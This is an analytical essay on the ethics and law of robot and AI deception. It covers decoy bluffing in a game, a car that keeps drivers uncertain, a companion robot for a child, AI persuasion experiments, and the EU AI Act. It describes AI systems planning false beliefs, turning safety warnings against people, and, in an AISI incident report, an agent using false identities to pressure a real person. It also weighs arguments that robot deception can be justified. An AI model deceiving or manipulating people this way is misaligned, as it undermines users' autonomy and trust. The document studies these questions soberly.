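Some deceptions need a defence that does not depend on consent, because asking permission first would spoil them. Ronald Arkin, Alan Wagner, Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell are among those who think robots should be capable of such deception. Part of their case, as Danaher presents it, is that sociable people deceive all the time by flattering, keeping opinions to themselves and avoiding awkward truths, and that robots will have to do the same to fit in.

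In Isaac and Bridewell's example, a friend asks what you thought of their poem and you reply, "You must have put a lot of work into it." The reply is evasive but within the norms of polite conversation. For Isaac and Bridewell, deception begins when a speaker violates those norms for an ulterior purpose, and whether it is wrong depends on the purpose. Danaher illustrates this view with someone who hides Jews in their basement and lies about it to the Nazi authorities. Most people would call that person a hero, so a robot that could never lie would sometimes do the wrong thing.

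Arkin and Jaeeun Shim classify robot deceptions by whom they mislead, who benefits, and whether they work through appearance or behaviour. The argument that a good purpose justifies deception is strongest when the misled person also benefits, as in the rehabilitation system that understated patients' effort. It does little to justify the decoy, which misleads a person for the robot's advantage and therefore needs that person's agreement. Since a robot has no interests of its own, the advantage may belong to whoever built or owns it.

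Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare a robot that lies for the greater good to a doctor. A Hippocratic text advised doctors to conceal most things from their patients, though support for the practice has declined considerably. To justify lying for a patient's benefit, a doctor has to be reasonably sure what the lie will do, and a robot may predict this less reliably than its makers hope.

Even a lie that works may do harm later. A placebo can relieve a patient's symptoms, but it depends on the patient's trust in the doctor, and patients will lose that trust if they learn that doctors often prescribe placebos. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this "cumulative harm". This harm could build up quickly with robots, because a manufacturer can program thousands of them to tell the same white lie, and one news story about it would reach many of their owners.

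Defenders can reply that this argument supports making deception rare rather than banning it. Medical ethics treats placebos this way, allowing them only if, for example, the condition often responds to them and the alternatives are ineffective or risky. But patients defer to a doctor's judgment expecting to recover and take charge of their own lives again. Chakraborti and Kambhampati observe that relationships between people and machines generally don't work this way. A household robot that manages its owner's beliefs as a temporary measure may keep doing so for as long as the robot is in use.

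Amanda and Noel Sharkey have a different worry, about robots that seem to care. According to Berzuk and colleagues, they build on Robert and Linda Sparrow's argument about robots in elder care. The Sparrows argue that people want others to care about them, but a robot cannot really care about anyone, so it can satisfy that wish only by deluding them. They also hold that people have a duty to see the world as it is. The Sharkeys add that old people lose some dignity if they treat a robotic baby or animal as though it were alive.

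Ethical behaviourism is one reply to this. Another is that we ask nurses to look after us well but do not require them to feel the affection their smiles suggest. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a patient can usually tell professional kindness from affection, while someone with dementia may not be able to tell a robotic seal from a live one.

The two sides disagree about whether a false belief can harm someone who is content with it. If it can, and dignity matters more than contentment, Berzuk and colleagues think any standard of informed consent is unlikely to satisfy the critics. This objection largely doesn't apply to the decoy, because the decoy works whether or not anyone thinks the robot has feelings.

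### A model built to help a teammate

Chakraborti and Kambhampati warn that a robot that works with people may already have the means to manipulate them, because it needs a model of what they believe and want. The arguments above all treat deception as something a designer decides to include, but a robot could mislead people without anyone intending harm and without misunderstanding its goal. It may know more than its teammate, or calculate faster, and find that misleading the teammate would help the team.

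The false explanation in their survey came from a real algorithm. When a person and a robot have different maps of a building, the person may not understand the robot's route. The robot looks for a change to the person's map that would make the route seem sensible, and offers that change as an explanation. The algorithm considers only changes that agree with the robot's own map, so its explanations are true as far as the robot knows. Without that restriction, the robot could offer the quicker, false explanation about the door. Chakraborti acknowledges that he developed the algorithms behind all the paper's cases for helpful purposes and needed to modify them only slightly. Gray and Breazeal's planner needs even less change, because switching it from informing a teammate to misleading an opponent requires only different mental-state goals.

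A human teammate might hesitate before telling such a lie, or feel guilty afterwards. A robot has no such reluctance unless somebody programs it in, so it may use an efficient deception that a person would have rejected.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the solution is for people to decide together what they will accept from machines, not to reformulate algorithms. This seems to undersell their own work, since their rule that explanations must agree with the robot's map is a good technical safeguard. But the rule would not be enough by itself, because a robot can also mislead with carefully chosen truths or by its movements, and the decoy involves no false statement.

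### What disclosure changes

Warning people that a robot might mislead them may not overcome most of these objections, because a robot with second-order awareness also tracks how the warning changes what they believe about the robot.

Suppose that 80% of newcomers play the object they see in the robot's hand, so the decoy wins 80% of the time. The owner then puts up a sign saying that the robot may try to mislead its opponents, and that share falls to 30%. If the robot keeps using the decoy, it wins only 30% of its games. But if it takes the sign into account and carries its object openly, it can win 70%. The robot is still manipulating people after the warning, but it now exploits their suspicion instead of their trust.

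A sign would protect people better if it truthfully gave the frequency with which the robot used the decoy. People could then play against that habit, and the robot could secure no more than an even chance. Disclosing only what the robot can do may instead give it one more belief to use. Publishing the frequency works only if the robot keeps to it. A false figure would be definitional deception, because people would have relied on it in deciding how to play.

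The second-order awareness problem is moral as well as technical. We warn people so that they can protect themselves by being more careful, but a robot that predicts how they will do this can turn their precautions against them. One possible rule would forbid a robot from planning around the effects of its own safety warnings. This would be hard to apply in a game, where the robot has to respond to suspicion somehow, but reasonable to expect of a robot that gives advice or sells things.

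Disclosure may also fail to change how people respond to a robot that seems human. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) divide designs into four levels. At level 0, a machine makes no claim to be like a human. At level 1, it has some humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine, which the paper calls a "transparent attempt at informed consent". At level 2, the machine lets people assume that it has aims of its own, and at level 3 it claims to have emotions or a self. Babel and colleagues think level 1 should be the standard for most uses, and level 3 acceptable only in rare cases such as preventing a suicide.

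Babel and colleagues acknowledge that a tutor or companion may be less effective if it keeps reminding people what it is. They also cite Marchegiani's argument that people can keep applying human social norms to a chatbot even when they know it is one. The reminder can also mislead. If the robot in the hidden-object game said "I am just a robot" while holding up the football, the statement would be true, but it might persuade the person that no trick was possible.

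### The decoy, the car and the child

The arguments so far suggest five questions to ask about any case: whether the person has consented, what they stand to lose, what they know about the robot, how well they can protect themselves, and whether the effect ends with the game.

The decoy does well on most of these. An adult has agreed to a contest whose rules allow concealment, and stands to lose only a game. They may not know that the robot can work out what they see, but they know that it is playing to win, and they can protect themselves by tossing a coin. The effect might outlast the game if the robot kept a record of how they played, or if they came to distrust robots in general. Experimental economists have a norm against deceiving participants partly for a similar reason. According to *What is considered deception in experimental economics*, people who have been deceived may not believe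 other researchers in the future. The decoy therefore seems acceptable between a robot and an adult who knows that bluffing is allowed, particularly if someone explains the trick afterwards and deletes the record. If they were playing for money, or the robot had sensors that a person would not expect, the explanation should come before the game.

The same test is much less favourable to a car that keeps drivers unsure whether it will push in, as the BAIT car does when set to maximise influence. The driver in the next lane has not agreed to a contest and has no contract with the car's maker. The maker could reply that human drivers also negotiate by edging forward, and that all road users accept some uncertainty. This defence is only partial, because human drivers do not usually estimate how uncertain other people are and choose movements to keep them uncertain.

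The stakes are also higher than in a game. The driver will usually lose only a few seconds, but a startled driver may brake hard, and the car's safety limit works only as well as the car predicts the danger. Learners and nervous drivers are less able to cope with this and may have no other way to get to work. The effect also lasts beyond one merge, because the controller shapes drivers' expectations over many encounters. Drivers may then apply those expectations to other autonomous cars that behave differently.

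Disclosure would help only if it included how cautious the cars are, which is what a nervous driver would most want to know. A maker could easily announce that its cars sometimes push in and sometimes give way. It would be less willing to reveal how cautious they are, because the cars would then lose much of their influence over other drivers.

Danaher counts autonomous vehicles among the robots with which people have only thin relations, so the charge of betrayal does not fit. The better objection is that the car gains an advantage over people by exposing them to a risk they have not agreed to. A published rule, such as taking turns at merges, might get the car into the lane about as often without leaving anyone unsure what it will do.

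In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz describe a scenario in which a household robot plays a hand-clapping game with a child. As the game speeds up, the child makes a mistake and pushes the robot in frustration, and a parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, puts a game on its chest screen and invites the child to sit in its warm lap. It also plays its manufacturer's jingle when someone touches it and looks happy.

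Bluffing a child in a game is innocent enough, and parents do it when they hide a coin in one hand and hold out both fists. But a small child's agreement to play means less than an adult's. A child who does not yet understand false beliefs, as the youngest in Wimmer and Perner's study apparently did not, can hardly agree to be given one. Parents have to decide for the child, and Berzuk and colleagues point out how this can be difficult when the robot is for an autistic child. The parents may have to accept the company's terms or do without a robot they feel their child needs. Even if they come to understand how the robot works, the child may not.

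The child may lose much more outside the game than in it. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that children regard robots as friends and tell them secrets they would not tell an adult, and the robot may be recording. Babel and colleagues use the term "Santa Claus AI" for the problem of deciding when and how to tell a child that the robot is not a person. A child who has relied on the robot for comfort may find this more upsetting than the end of a game.

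Arnold and Scheutz argue, without judging the scenario, that researchers will have to follow such effects for longer than a typical lab visit and study what happens between the child and the parent as well as between the child and the robot. They also ask whose interests the robot is serving. It might be serving the child's interest in comfort, the parent's in discipline, or the company's in having its jingle associated with happy moments.

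Danaher's argument about betrayal is strongest here, because a shared history of games is the sort of thing that makes a relationship thick. He holds that the robot owes its loyalty to the people who live with it, not to the company that made it. It may still face a conflict between a child who confides in it and a parent who wants to know what the child said, as a person may when two friends want different things. The jingle involves no such conflict, because it does nothing for anyone in the family. It is also harder to defend than a bluff in a guessing game, because a child can learn to see through the bluff by playing but cannot find out what the jingle is for.

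## Outside the laboratory: observed cases and the law

Nearly all the real robots described so far belonged to researchers, who decided what the robots did and usually who met them. The closest case on public roads is a change that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made to its cars' driving style.

*Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (electrive, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars now hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and overtake faster. The Wall Street Journal also documented cars making illegal U-turns and slowing at stop signs without stopping. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company had reprogrammed the cars to drive confidently and assertively because overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. The Journal's reporter said in an interview carried by KRWG (2025) that Waymo had told her it did not set out to make the cars bend the rules of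 the road.

InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* also quotes a blogger who found that the cars wait a few extra seconds at stop signs and yield generously at crosswalks. If the woman cuts in because she expects a Waymo to give way, she is doing what people in the driving experiments did once they could predict the car. A more assertive car may well change what other drivers expect, and she might then stop cutting in.

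But a car can push in sooner because its programmers set it to accept smaller gaps in traffic. Unlike the BAIT controller, such a car does not need a model of what the driver behind it expects. Waymo confirmed only a change in driving style, and nobody in these reports measured whether other drivers now yield more.

The field study with older adults mentioned earlier is the closest example among companion robots, but researchers ran it. Neither case documents a deployed robot that plans what a person will believe.

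### Persuasion by software

The evidence about software that talks to people is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether language models are more persuasive than skilled humans. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and two other universities, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

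In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

Randomly recruited laypeople shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points compared with the control group, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems shifted them by about 13. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but still shifted opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

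In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, the researchers found no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months.

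The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were inaccurate.

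Software can also try to deceive people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a security test, run with some safeguards deliberately switched off, in which an AI agent used false identities to pressure a real person.

Little of this applies to the hidden-object game. A robot crossing a room with a football gives its opponent one signal at walking pace, so it cannot overwhelm the opponent with claims. It also cannot pretend to be someone else while the opponent is watching. Participants in the persuasion experiments had no particular reason to see their partner as a rival, whereas the robot's opponent knows that only one of them can win. Hackenburg and colleagues also told the AI to persuade people by providing information, not to plant a particular false belief, so their results measure persuasion rather than deception.

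People's difficulty in spotting false claims could matter if the robot talked while it played. Under rules that allow lying, it might give several plausible reasons to think it was playing the football. But an opponent who expected lies might ignore them, and the experiments did not test that situation.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that manipulate or deceive people. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

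The ban covers selling or using such a system, but only if all of the following conditions are met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

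The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission recommends a narrow reading because the fines are high.

Gray and Breazeal's demonstration would probably fall outside the Act. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing happens in the real world. Suppose instead that one company sells the hidden-object game in Europe and another sells a car that keeps other drivers unsure whether it will push in, as the BAIT car does when set to maximise influence. Suppose also that both products count as AI systems under the Act.

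### The technique

The Commission describes a deceptive technique as presenting false or misleading information that deceives people, or is meant to, and influences their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. The decoy clearly presents misleading information. Although the robot really is carrying the football, the Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques also include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. Holding up a football while hiding a cylinder can fairly be described this way.

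It is less clear that the decoy undermines anyone's free choice. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, in which people know that someone is trying to influence them and can freely accept it. One of its examples is a system that openly uses subliminal techniques to teach a language to people who have agreed. Players are in a similar position if they know that the robot may bluff, but not otherwise.

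The car might present no false information, since drivers may be right about how often it pushes in, but it could still use a purposefully manipulative technique. The Commission describes such techniques as designed to influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines people's autonomy, typically by exploiting a cognitive bias, a psychological weakness or a person's situation. A controller that chooses movements to keep drivers uncertain, so that they will yield, could well qualify. Showing that it meant no harm would not exempt the maker from the ban, because the Commission does not require an intention to harm.

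An effect on behaviour is enough, so a company also could not avoid the ban by training a system to mislead, as Aitchison and colleagues did, instead of specifying deception as a goal.

### The distorted decision

The distortion has to be substantial, so the Commission excludes minor influences. Borrowing from consumer law, it usually considers how the system would affect an average member of the targeted group. Authorities can act before the effect occurs if it is likely.

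Gray and Breazeal's online study would be useful evidence on this point, because it suggests that the decoy changed many people's decisions.

Whether it impaired their ability to make an informed decision is more debatable. The Commission considers a decision informed when people know the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may affect their own behaviour. Players learn from the rules what their options are and what they stand to lose. They do not know which object the robot has played, but working that out is the point of the game. They may also not know that the robot can predict what they will see, so the company would be in a stronger position if it explained this before they played.

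The car also changes people's decisions, since drivers in the BAIT simulator made less progress when the controller was set to influence them. These drivers do not know how cautious the car is and, unlike the players, have not chosen to take part in a contest, though slowing down at a single merge might count as a minor influence.

### Significant harm

The decoy would almost certainly not cause significant harm, even if it met every other condition. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It treats bruises and temporary discomfort as minor, and losing a guessing game is less serious than either.

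The Commission's closest example is security training that sends people fake phishing messages. The training deceives them and distorts their behaviour, but only temporarily and without significant harm, so the ban does not apply. A harmless game probably falls outside the ban for the same reason.

The answer could change if people bet large sums against the robot, because the deception might then cause serious financial loss. It could also change if the players were children, because Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. That ban also applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The Commission gives the example of a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, but says the ban does not affect AI toys and games in general.

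For the car, a delay of a few seconds is not significant harm, but a serious crash is. The harm can also fall on someone else, such as the driver behind a person who brakes hard, but it must result from the distorted behaviour. If the car hits someone whose driving it has not influenced, road-safety and liability law applies instead.

The car's maker would therefore need to know whether uncertainty makes drivers brake or swerve so dangerously that a serious crash is reasonably likely. A simulator study with 30 drivers cannot establish this. The car's safety limit would count in the maker's favour, because the Commission asks whether a company could have foreseen the harm and took appropriate steps to prevent it. On present evidence, the car probably falls outside the ban too, but a series of crashes among startled drivers could bring it within the ban.

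EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices even when they cause no significant harm, so it could still cover a robot whose bluff persuaded a customer to buy something.

### Standards and principles

Some standards and principles address robot deception more directly, but they are not legally binding. The first edition of BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, advised that robots should not be able to deceive, according to IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe*.

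Taken literally, this would rule out Gray and Breazeal's robot and many helpful robots with the same planning skills. A rule about when a robot may deceive people would be more workable than a ban on the ability to do so.

The advice comes from BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which was withdrawn on 27 March 2023, according to its catalogue entry. Its replacement, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), offers designers, managers and others guidance on identifying ethical hazards, including psychological and social ones.

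The principles of robotics published by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council are narrower and only advisory. Under them, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be clear that a robot is a machine. The decoy seems compatible with both when the opponent is an ordinary adult, who can see that they are playing against a machine.

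In June 2017, the IEEE, an international engineering association, approved a project to develop the *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*. The draft defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. It would require organisations to produce evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. The IEEE still listed the standard as an active project in August 2026, so it does not yet bind anyone.

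This definition would cover the decoy if the robot's opponent counts as its user. It fits the car less well, because the driver in the next lane is not its user. Article 5(1)(a) avoids this problem by protecting anyone whose behaviour the system distorts.
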